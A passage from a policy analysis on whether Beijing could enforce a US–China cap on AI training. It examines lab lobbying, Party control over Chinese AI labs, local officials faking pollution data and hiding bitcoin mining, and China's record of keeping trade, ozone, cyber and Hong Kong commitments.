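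The subscribers' case seems weak if their only evidence is speeches. The Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself prove that they agreed on it, and companies may lawfully ask the government to regulate them. A signed pact on capability limits would be much riskier, since customers who win an antitrust case can collect triple damages. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With such guidance, labs would know what the Justice Department planned to prosecute, but customers could still sue.

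A law carrying out an agreement with China would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Antitrust is therefore a good reason for labs to prefer a public limit to a private one, but not a good reason to oppose both.

The companies' calls for limits can easily be read as self-serving. Altman and Brockman made their proposal four weeks after an election that went badly for the industry's candidates, with a more hostile Congress about to take office. By suggesting a yardstick early, OpenAI could influence the rules it will have to follow. A limit might also protect today's leading labs from newcomers. Brockman and his wife had meanwhile given $25 million to a network that works against stricter regulation. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics think Anthropic's safety policies would also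 benefit its business.

But a lab that sincerely feared superintelligence might also keep racing while its rivals raced, and ask for a limit that bound them all. Brockman could consistently want one national limit on the most dangerous systems and fewer state rules for everything else. His donations make that harder to believe, but they don't rule it out.

A company's motive for supporting a limit may matter less to Beijing than what the company would gain once the limit was in force. A lab whose lead the limit protected would have a selfish reason to report or sue a rival that broke it. A sincerely worried lab might be less reliable if its leaders decided that superintelligence was coming anyway and that only they could build it safely. Beijing would learn more from whether OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for a statute that made them announce every large training run in advance and let competitors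 sue them than from trying to judge their motives.

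## Case reports: the Communist Party's power over Chinese AI labs

An American AI company that dislikes a limit can lobby senators, fund their opponents or go to court. A Chinese company can lobby too, usually in private, but it can't openly defy the Communist Party and expect to stay in business. The Party's power should make a limit easier to enforce in China, but it also means a lab would find it hard to refuse if the Party told it to break the limit in secret.

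### How the Party reaches inside a private company

Labs deal with registration more often than any other control. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to test it and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. Under official guidance from 2024, the company should try at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The early rules were mainly meant to stop AI from disrupting censorship. Regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content and to govern companion chatbots (Sheehan 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*).

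Regulators can get a product withdrawn without going to court. Some large platforms suspended their role-play features after new rules on human-like chatbots, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a lab could train a very dangerous model for its own use without registering it. The legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. A training limit would therefore need new rules in China as well as in the United States, though China's State Council could issue them without a legislative vote.

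The Party also has members inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and by official count about 73% of private companies had one at the end of 2017. The Party committee in a state-owned company discusses major decisions before the board does, but in a private company it has no formal veto. Its stated job there is to see that the company follows the law and Party policy. A committee in an AI lab would still be well placed to hear about a banned training run or to pass on an instruction to start one.

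The state has bought small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in some companies. In April 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The known examples are mostly in news, video and social media, where the Party wants a say over content, so they are weak evidence of who controls the AI labs.

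Money and computing power probably matter more. Chinese cities' investment funds have put money into labs such as Zhipu. State-owned telecom companies run many of the large data centres, and a state-owned company supplies most of the country's electricity. Beijing could end a large training run by cutting off its power, even if the lab refused to cooperate.

Some American officials doubt that any Chinese company is really private because of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. People who obstruct that work can face up to 15 days' detention. Chinese officials reply that the same law requires intelligence agencies to respect citizens' rights. The wording may not matter much, because a lab that depends on the state for licences,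 finance and electricity would struggle to refuse a request even if the law allowed it to.

### Ant Group's ten days

Beijing's most dramatic public use of this power came in November 2020. Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The securities regulator had cleared the Shanghai listing on 21 October. Three days later, Ma gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation.

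On 2 November, four agencies summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives. Regulators also published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant kept only about 2% of its loans on its own books. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. These events are on the public record, but the Wall Street Journal's report that Xi Jinping made the decision himself relies on unnamed officials.

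A wider crackdown followed. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from stores days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects. Ma gave up control of Ant. The government began to relent in 2022 as the economy slowed, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting of entrepreneurs that also included Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder.

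Ant's case supports the claim that Beijing could stop a lab within days. The suspension came ten days after Ma's speech, and neither he nor the company challenged it in court. But regulators had approved the listing less than two weeks before the suspension, so Beijing could presumably lift a limit on AI just as suddenly. Stopping a share sale is also easier than stopping a training run, because a company's planned listing date is public.

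### DeepSeek, Manus and the limits on people and money

Since 2025 Beijing has tightened its control over AI researchers and over who may invest in their companies. Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Officials tell AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds researchers' passports | Unnamed sources |
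| March 2026 | Authorities stop two founders of Manus from leaving China | Unnamed sources |
| April 2026 | Agencies tell labs, including Moonshot AI, to refuse American capital unless they have clearance | Press reports |
| April 2026 | The planning commission orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | Published order |
| September 2026 | The State Council allows exit bans on people who break technology export rules | Published regulation |
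| September 2026 | Some AI executives' spouses and children need permission to travel | Unnamed sources |

The Wall Street Journal's sources, as reported in Taipei Times (2025), said the first warnings reflected fears that experts might reveal how far Chinese AI had come, or that the United States might detain them to use in negotiations. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from officials in the main technology hubs, not an official ban.

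NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* repeats a report that the government was also helping to decide who could invest in DeepSeek. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that nobody had confirmed whether the travel limits came from the state or from DeepSeek's own managers, or how many of its roughly 130 employees they covered. By May 2026 similar limits had reportedly spread to other companies, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, though The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* notes that the distinction is blurred in practice.

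These reports are probably right in outline, because several news organisations found separate sources over 18 months and the government has since published rules that would permit much of what they described. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who says outsiders will learn how Beijing uses the rules only "after there are cases of implementation". The newest claim, about families, is less certain. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes it to sources who said officials had so far told only some executives.

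Manus is the best test of how far these powers reach, because the company had tried to escape them. It makes an AI agent that runs on other companies' models. In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that the planning commission summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March 2026, questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China. That account comes from three people who spoke to the Financial Times.

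On 27 April the commission published a one-line order prohibiting the investment and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta said it had complied with the law (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). By 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus said it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a "rare unwinding" of such a deal.

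So Beijing undid a sale between an American company and one based in Singapore. A lab that moved abroad to escape a Chinese limit might not escape it, at least while its founders had reason to visit China. But Beijing took about four months to issue the order, and Meta took weeks to carry it out. A lab could finish a large training run in that time. Beijing was also trying to keep a technology for China, and it might be much less eager to stop a Chinese lab from building one.

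### The October 2026 export draft

Two Chinese ministries acted on the same desire to keep technology at home when they published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 proposed bans and 26 restrictions, and 23 of the 40 items concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Companies would need a licence to export some other models, including those with at least 2 trillion parameters. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size.

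The draft has large exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the ministries took comments until 15 November but required companies to register certain transfers immediately. It also cites an earlier Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, which would have been stricter than the published draft.

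Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, gave more detail in 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Officials had consulted leading companies for months and changed some of the technical criteria as the industry developed. The criteria include training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and ranking among the world's ten best models. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, six days after the draft appeared.

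The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is the most useful part of the draft export rule for anyone designing a restraint commitment. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, so regulators in both countries have begun to sort models by training compute. But 10²⁶ is a hundred times the ceiling in the 2025 treaty draft, and the Chinese rule applies to exporting a model, not to training it. A lab could train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP and comply by keeping it in China. The commerce ministry said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", a reason it could later give for limiting training.

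### Would Beijing stop something it wanted?

The Party had little reason to value Ant's lending business, which worried financial regulators, but it badly wants leading AI labs. A better comparison is nuclear power, which Beijing was trying to expand quickly before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Within a week of the disaster, the State Council had stopped approving new plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones. It didn't resume approvals until October 2012, and then only for sites on the coast. This shows that Chinese leaders will delay a strategic technology because they fear an accident. But they let work continue on most reactors already under construction, and no rival was going to gain a decisive advantage while China waited.

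Beijing has also held back AI products. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot, China's best-known answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after the new registration rules had taken effect. Baidu missed out on several months of users while American companies were signing up millions, but the delay didn't stop it from training better models. There is no publicly known case of Beijing making a leading lab abandon a training run because the model might be dangerous.

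Washington can therefore be fairly confident that Beijing could enforce a limit on its best-known labs, but much less confident that Beijing would want to keep enforcing it. Smaller companies and distant provinces are harder to control, since local officials often have their own reasons to be lenient. Even the leading labs can surprise the government. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

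Beijing's tight control of the leading labs can also help Washington judge whether a company or the state is behind a violation. A small start-up might well have evaded the authorities, but if Alibaba trained a model above the limit and Beijing did nothing for a month, Washington should suspect that Beijing had allowed it.

### Would a secret order stay secret?

In China, the Party oversees the courts and controls the press, so an investor who learned of a secret state project would find it risky to publicise it. The travel limits make exposure even less likely. The 2025 treaty draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers, but a researcher can't easily leave to claim it if her employer holds her passport, and she may be even less willing to try if her family can't leave.

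Chinese secrets do leak, though. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from I-Soon, a private company in Shanghai that hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The reports about passports at DeepSeek, which are also leaks, suggest that people in the Chinese AI industry will talk to foreign reporters about things the government would rather keep quiet, although talking about travel rules is much less dangerous than revealing a military project.

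The free press and independent courts of the United States have often been slow to expose companies' secret work for the state. The National Security Agency began collecting data from Microsoft and other technology companies under its PRISM program in 2007. Yahoo went to a secret court to challenge an order to cooperate, and lost in 2008. The public learned about the program only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists. Congress had authorised this kind of surveillance and some of its members knew about the program, but they couldn't discuss it openly.

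Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, became public much faster than PRISM. The contract began in September 2017, employees who objected discussed it internally, and Gizmodo reported it the following March. Thousands of staff signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Maven probably came out sooner because many Google employees could find out about it, while PRISM was classified and few people at each company knew of it. A covert training run would more likely resemble PRISM. If the run took a year and stayed secret as long as PRISM did, it would leak about five years after it finished.

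Washington also has legal powers to make its labs cooperate. Besides the export-control letters it used against Anthropic, it can make a foreign owner sell an American company, much as Beijing did with Manus. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to report large training runs. Under surveillance law, the government can compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' data and forbid them to talk about it. But an American lab can refuse in public and sue, which no Chinese lab could expect to do. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court and won at least a temporary order against the government.

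American institutions therefore make it harder for the government to arrange secret work and somewhat harder to hide it. But Beijing shouldn't count on them to expose a covert program in time, and Washington should count on Chinese institutions even less.

A rival could therefore be worse off with a partner that controls its labs tightly, even if that partner is more likely to comply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival's payoffs are the same as in the earlier example: 10 if the agreement is kept, -5 if inspectors catch a violation early, and -40 if the state runs a hidden program. A government with loose control has a 20% chance of an early-caught violation by a company and a 3% chance of a hidden program, while a government with tight control has chances of 5% and 15%. The government with tight control is slightly more likely to comply, at 80% instead of 77%, but the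 agreement's expected value to the rival is only 1.75, compared with 5.5 under loose control.

To address this danger, Washington could ask Beijing to let inspectors interview lab staff without a manager or Party official present, and to exempt those staff and their families from the travel limits. Beijing might refuse because it really does fear losing its researchers to American companies. The United States could make that refusal harder to justify by promising that its labs would not hire anyone who left under the exemption, but it would then have to find another way for whistleblowers to make a living.

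## Enforcement studies: growth goals and local governments in China

Beijing can stop a well-known lab, but a limit on AI would also depend on officials in the provinces and cities where the data centres are, and they may prefer to let training continue. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here the central government) gives a task to an agent (a city government) that has different goals and knows more about local conditions.

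The Party promotes local officials partly on how well they meet their targets. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, note that economic growth has counted for more than other goals, even at the environment's expense. A mayor who shuts down a data centre gives up investment and tax revenue, while the benefits of a safer world go mostly to other people.

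Researchers have studied this problem most closely in air pollution. In 2013 the central government ordered cuts in fine particles of 25% around Beijing, 20% around Shanghai and 15% in the Pearl River Delta by 2017, according to a Development Asia presentation (2022). City governments had to make the cuts, and many also reported the measurements.

### False readings

Local environmental bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or send Beijing a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that published their readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately rose by 35%. The cities used the same equipment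 to measure PM10 as before, and satellites detected no change in air pollution.

Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities individually and found statistically clear underreporting in 33. It was more common in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Sulphur dioxide readings, which rarely determined a city's pollution score, showed no clear jump, so officials seem to have falsified mainly the numbers that affected their careers.

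Automation made false readings much harder, but officials could still improve their scores by cleaning the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used satellite data to show that air within 3 km of a monitor became 3.2% cleaner than air in unmonitored areas. Automation had no significant effect on pollution across whole cities. They also found 121 official documents from 72 cities ordering measures such as traffic restrictions near the monitors. If inspectors metered only China's registered data centres, a city could similarly keep those within the limit and let a lab train its models elsewhere.

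Stricter limits also seem to have led to worse data. From July 2014, coal power plants had to keep sulphur dioxide below 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust in most regions, and below 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' own monitors with NASA satellite data. Plants under the looser limit reported a fall of about 33%, while satellites recorded a fall of 21%. Plants under the stricter limit reported a fall of 51%, while satellites recorded almost no change. The comparison covers only 35 plants, so chance may have affected the result, but it fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deep agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat.

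### Inspectors from Beijing

Between January 2016 and September 2017, the central government sent inspection teams to all 31 mainland provinces, usually for a month each. Serving or recently retired ministers and provincial leaders led the teams, so local officials couldn't easily ignore them. According to Feng and colleagues, the authorities detained 1,527 people for breaking environmental laws and held 18,199 officials accountable.

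Karplus and Wu found in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (2021) that sulphur dioxide at Chinese coal plants fell by 25–27% while inspectors were in town and returned to its old level within about two months. Managers had switched on equipment that removes sulphur or cut electricity output, both of which were easy to reverse. Emissions rebounded soonest at plants that answered to the central government, perhaps because their managers outranked the city officials who remained after the inspectors left.

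Studies disagree about how much improvement lasted. Feng and colleagues found a small immediate gain in overall air quality and some lasting reduction in PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant effect on sulphur dioxide and called the inspections' effectiveness "rather limited".

Even so, China's air pollution fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, according to University of Chicago figures reproduced by Development Asia. The United States took from 1970 to 1994 to achieve a similar cut. Chinese leaders kept up the pressure for years, improved the monitoring and eventually got most of what they wanted.

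Partial compliance would undermine an AI limit more than it undermines a clean-air policy. Air quality depends on total emissions, so a clean-air policy can succeed even if a tenth of the factories ignore it. But a single lab that ignores a training limit could produce the model the limit was meant to prevent. The US government would also be unlikely to wait seven years for enforcement to improve.

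### The cloud company that mined bitcoin

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer match for AI because it also uses warehouses full of specialised computers. China began to crack down on mining in 2018. Xiao Yi, the Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, was meanwhile helping a local mining company pose as a big-data and cloud-computing business (Shen 2023, *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*). He told the company to "put up a performance" for visiting officials and had government departments fabricate electricity statistics. He also helped it raise 2.4 billion yuan ($354 million) in government financing.

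Between 2017 and 2020 the company ran 160,000 machines, which used a tenth of the city's electricity. If each machine drew 1.3 kilowatts, as a popular model of the time did, together they needed about 200 megawatts. That much power could run roughly 150,000 H100 chips, enough to reach the 2025 treaty draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. The details about the company come from a state television program made to denounce Xiao, but Beijing had little reason to exaggerate how thoroughly a city had deceived it.

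The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021, two months after the government announced a nationwide ban. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) cites Cambridge University estimates that China still produced 21% of the world's new bitcoin that December. The estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the true share is uncertain. One miner told Forkast that many local governments had made money from mining, and that he expected the miners with the best connections to survive the ban.

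### Why nuclear safety worked better

China's civil nuclear industry has a much better record, even though its regulator isn't independent. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of the environment ministry, which answers to the Party. But it has specialist staff and keeps inspectors at the power stations. It also invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its work in 2010 and 2016. China has never reported a serious accident at a power reactor.

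Foreign companies have provided another check. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that had helped build the Taishan plant, had asked the US government for help with a problem there. The Chinese regulator then disclosed that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and said that radiation outside the plant was normal. The operator did not shut the reactor down until the end of July. This was slow, but Framatome's access to technical data made the problem difficult to keep quiet.

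An AI treaty could copy much of this by giving a Chinese regulator skilled staff and regular foreign reviews, without asking the Party to create an agency it doesn't control. But the incentives would be different, because a lab might gain a great deal from a banned training run, while a nuclear operator gains nothing from a meltdown. China also chooses which civil nuclear sites to offer for the IAEA inspections that check for diversion to weapons. The United States could hardly accept letting China choose which data centres to offer for inspection.

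### What officials are rewarded for in AI

China's national AI targets mostly concern adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative, published in August 2025, aims to raise the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI Plus across the economy, along with better AI laws and ethics rules. A limit on deployment would conflict directly with these targets, but a cap on training wouldn't necessarily threaten provincial officials' careers, because a province could pursue the targets with existing models.

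Local subsidies are a bigger obstacle to a training cap. In December 2024 Shenzhen promised up to 500 million yuan a year in "training vouchers", which help companies pay for the computing power to train models. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers the following summer. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Under a cap, local officials would have to tell their superiors that a project they had subsidised was now illegal.

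In July 2025 Xi complained about the rush to invest, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. This suggests that the central government has trouble restraining local governments even when it only wants to reduce waste.

The Cyberspace Administration has often relied on campaign-style enforcement, meaning short, intense drives to apply a rule on orders from above. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and by June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Campaigns can work against illegal content, which a regulator can delete whenever it finds it. But a lab that finishes a banned training run between campaigns already has the model and can copy it.

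A permanent system would need ministries to cooperate, but their powers overlap, which Asia Society describes as partly deliberate. Xi has divided AI among senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge. Cai Qi has influence over internet regulation and security, while Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and technology. The planning commission under Ding promotes data centres, and a limit would require it to restrict them.

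Companies may resist as well. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, reportedly met opposition when it tried to list the data that companies held. An agency trying to register even small clusters of AI chips, as the 2025 draft requires, should expect at least as much opposition. The military also has teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for useful commercial technology, and a civilian inspector might not dare to question a lab that works with them.

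### A dozen labs or thousands of factories

The pollution studies may make enforcement look harder than it would be for AI. By the end of 2013, the government required 14,410 firms to upload emissions data every hour. Perhaps a dozen Chinese companies train AI models near the frontier, and Beijing could put permanent inspectors in every one of those companies. Karplus and colleagues also found that large power plants met the new limits sooner than small ones, partly because the large plants had newer equipment.

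How much this helps depends on where the limit is set. Under the 2025 draft's assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy almost 12,000 H100s for 100 days. Few companies could assemble that many chips or easily hide them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need fewer than 120 chips for the same period, which a university or a mid-sized cloud company could own. Beijing could probably enforce a high limit by watching a few firms, but enforcing a low one would require local governments across the country to cooperate.

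Big companies can also be hard to police for political reasons. The centrally owned power plants were large and easy to find, yet they resumed polluting before the others did. A lab that Beijing regards as a national champion might similarly assume that no regulator would dare punish it.

### Telling evasion from a state program

An American observer who found an undeclared cluster could start by asking who benefited from it. Local evasion is more likely if a city has invested heavily in the lab and the electricity records sent to Beijing are also false. A state program is more likely if a central agency allocated the chips, staff came from several competing labs, or the military guarded the building. State ownership alone is weak evidence of a state program, since the centrally owned power plants violated Beijing's orders.

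Beijing expected to spend more than 2 billion yuan on the automated air-monitoring network that later exposed its own officials' false reports. A government that paid for similar meters in data centres, and let foreigners see the readings, would be giving up much of its ability to cheat. Punishing somebody once cheating is discovered is weaker evidence of good faith, because a government could punish a mayor to protect a secret program.

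Washington would probably learn the most by requesting access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it initially sees an 80% chance that a city is responsible and a 20% chance that the state is. Suppose also that Beijing would admit inspectors within a week 60% of the time in the first case but only 10% of the time in the second. The chance of a state program would then fall to 4% if Beijing admits them and rise to 36% if it refuses. The increase would be alarming, but local evasion would still be more likely, since Beijing might refuse out of embarrassment or to protect a nearby military site.

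At 4%, Washington should keep to its own limit and ask for a remedy that bypasses the city, such as power meters that send readings to both capitals at once, rather than settle for a month-long crackdown. At 36%, it would be sensible to prepare to resume training while continuing to demand access. If Washington left the agreement over every hidden cluster, it would lose Chinese restraint that was mostly holding and give Beijing a reason to conceal local violations instead of reporting them.

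## The compliance record: how China has kept its international commitments

China's record of keeping promises to other governments is the most direct evidence Washington has about how Beijing would treat an AI limit. Most arguments about that record concern a few commitments made since 1984. Governments choose which promises to make, so even a perfect record might be weak evidence that China would keep a harder promise.

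### Trade rules and purchase targets

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiation. It promised to cut tariffs to specified levels, which other countries could easily check. It also promised broader reforms, such as letting state-owned companies buy and sell on commercial grounds. A WTO member that suspects a breach can take the case to a panel of outside experts, and if the loser doesn't comply, the winner may be allowed to retaliate with tariffs.

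China did better on the precise promises. By its own account, it cut its average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% in 2010. It has also usually changed its rules after losing a case. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) lists 12 disputes that went to litigation. In one, China charged 25% on car parts imported as kits, instead of its normal 10% tariff on parts. The WTO adopted a ruling against this in January 2009, and China repealed the charge by the end of August. Zhou, in *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, calls China's implementation of such rulings "impressive".

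Zhou also finds that China has broken rules temporarily, repeated some breaches, and introduced new regulations after complying. WTO rules make such breaches easier because a losing country usually owes nothing for the years before the ruling. China had collected the charge on kits for about four years, which gave carmakers a reason to buy their parts in China. A lab that broke an AI limit for four years would also keep what it had gained.

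CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* concludes that China has not made deep, systematic reforms and that its compliance with WTO rulings has been mixed. Zhou and Kong's *The misconceptions about China's WTO compliance untenable*, written for China's state broadcaster, argues that China has implemented rulings in a "timely and satisfactory fashion". According to Inside U.S. Trade's *Chinese business rep*, a Chinese business chamber has argued that the United States shouldn't count rulings when it judges whether China follows WTO rules.

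China's worst result on a trade promise was on one that anyone could measure. In the "Phase One" deal of January 2020, it agreed to buy about $502 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than it would have bought at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought 57% of the total, which was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

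Beijing says it honoured the deal despite the pandemic and American export restrictions. The pandemic did stop most travel, and regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, but Bown thought the targets were unrealistic from the start. China did better on the deal's technical promises, and by October 2020 American officials said it had acted on at least 50 of the 57 about farm trade. The deal had no outside judge, so Washington's main remedy was more tariffs. Washington didn't open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025.

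### A banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used this gas to make insulation foam. Governments report their own production under the treaty, but scientists can also measure the gas in the air.

In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Later that year, evidence emerged that 18 Chinese companies were using the gas in foam, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The scientists who traced the gas wrote in Dialogue Earth that the increase came mainly from eastern China, based on air measurements from South Korea and Japan.

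Chinese officials questioned whether the illegal production they had found was large enough to explain the increase, but also stepped up inspections. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes annually before the increase. NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes 60% of the global fall to eastern China, plus or minus 30 percentage points. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* notes that emissions began to fall shortly after scientists drew attention to the problem.

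NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. The violation looks like weak enforcement rather than cheating by the state, since nobody has produced evidence that Beijing ordered or protected the production. The foreign monitoring stations were especially useful because Chinese officials couldn't alter their readings, whereas officials in some cities had altered their own pollution data.

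But it took more than five years to notice and trace the emissions, and an AI training run wouldn't release a gas that a station in South Korea could detect.

### Two promises on one day

At a press conference in the White House Rose Garden on 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced an agreement on cyber theft, and Xi made a separate promise about the South China Sea. Neither commitment was part of a treaty.

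According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They could still spy on each other's governments and armed forces. Beforehand, Washington had threatened sanctions over Chinese hacking, which gave Beijing a reason to agree.

No inspectors checked whether China kept the pledge, but the American security company FireEye was already tracking Chinese hackers. According to Lawfare, FireEye studied 182 break-ins at American targets by 72 groups and found that break-ins fell steadily before the agreement and quickly after it. The Christian Science Monitor reports that FireEye's count fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful in 2016. The newspaper also quotes a sceptic who thought the sample was too small to show a trend.

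Part of the fall came before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused all of it. Lawfare also published an analysis suggesting that American exposure of the hackers had helped Xi, who was centralising control of the military and trying to stop officials from using state resources for unauthorised work. The hackers may also have become harder to detect or switched to targets in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

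Some break-ins were also hard to classify. Chinese hackers installed "back doors" at at least two American companies in 2016, but FireEye saw no sign that they had stolen data, according to Carrier Management (2016). Both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been looking for military secrets, which the pledge allowed. An Obama administration official told reporters that the government wasn't yet ready to say China was fully complying (NDTV). An AI agreement that limited commercial training but exempted military work would cause similar disputes.

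In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal companies' secrets. China denied the accusations and said it opposed commercial cyber theft. If the American account is right, the pledge helped for two or three years. By then the United States had imposed tariffs partly because of technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain by holding back.

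Xi's other promise was that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, where it had turned reefs into artificial islands with runways. By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on the islands, and in 2018 American intelligence reportedly found missiles on three of them. China says it has a right to defend its own territory and blames American patrols for militarising the area. Xi stated only an intention and didn't define "militarization", but most listeners would have understood him to be ruling out missiles.

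Outsiders could see the Spratly violation much more easily than a computer break-in, yet China kept building. Washington had threatened sanctions over hacking, but it threatened no comparable penalty if China went back on Xi's statement about the islands. The islands also mattered more to Beijing, which regards them as Chinese territory and wants bases there.

### Hong Kong's fifty years

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, a legally binding treaty, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, civil liberties and way of life for 50 years after Britain handed the territory over in 1997. The treaty set up no court or permanent monitoring body, but diplomats and journalists could easily see what was happening there.

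China kept much of this promise for two decades, and Hong Kong still has its own currency and customs territory. But in June 2020, after a year of huge protests, Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. In 2021 it cut the number of directly elected legislators from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the treaty.

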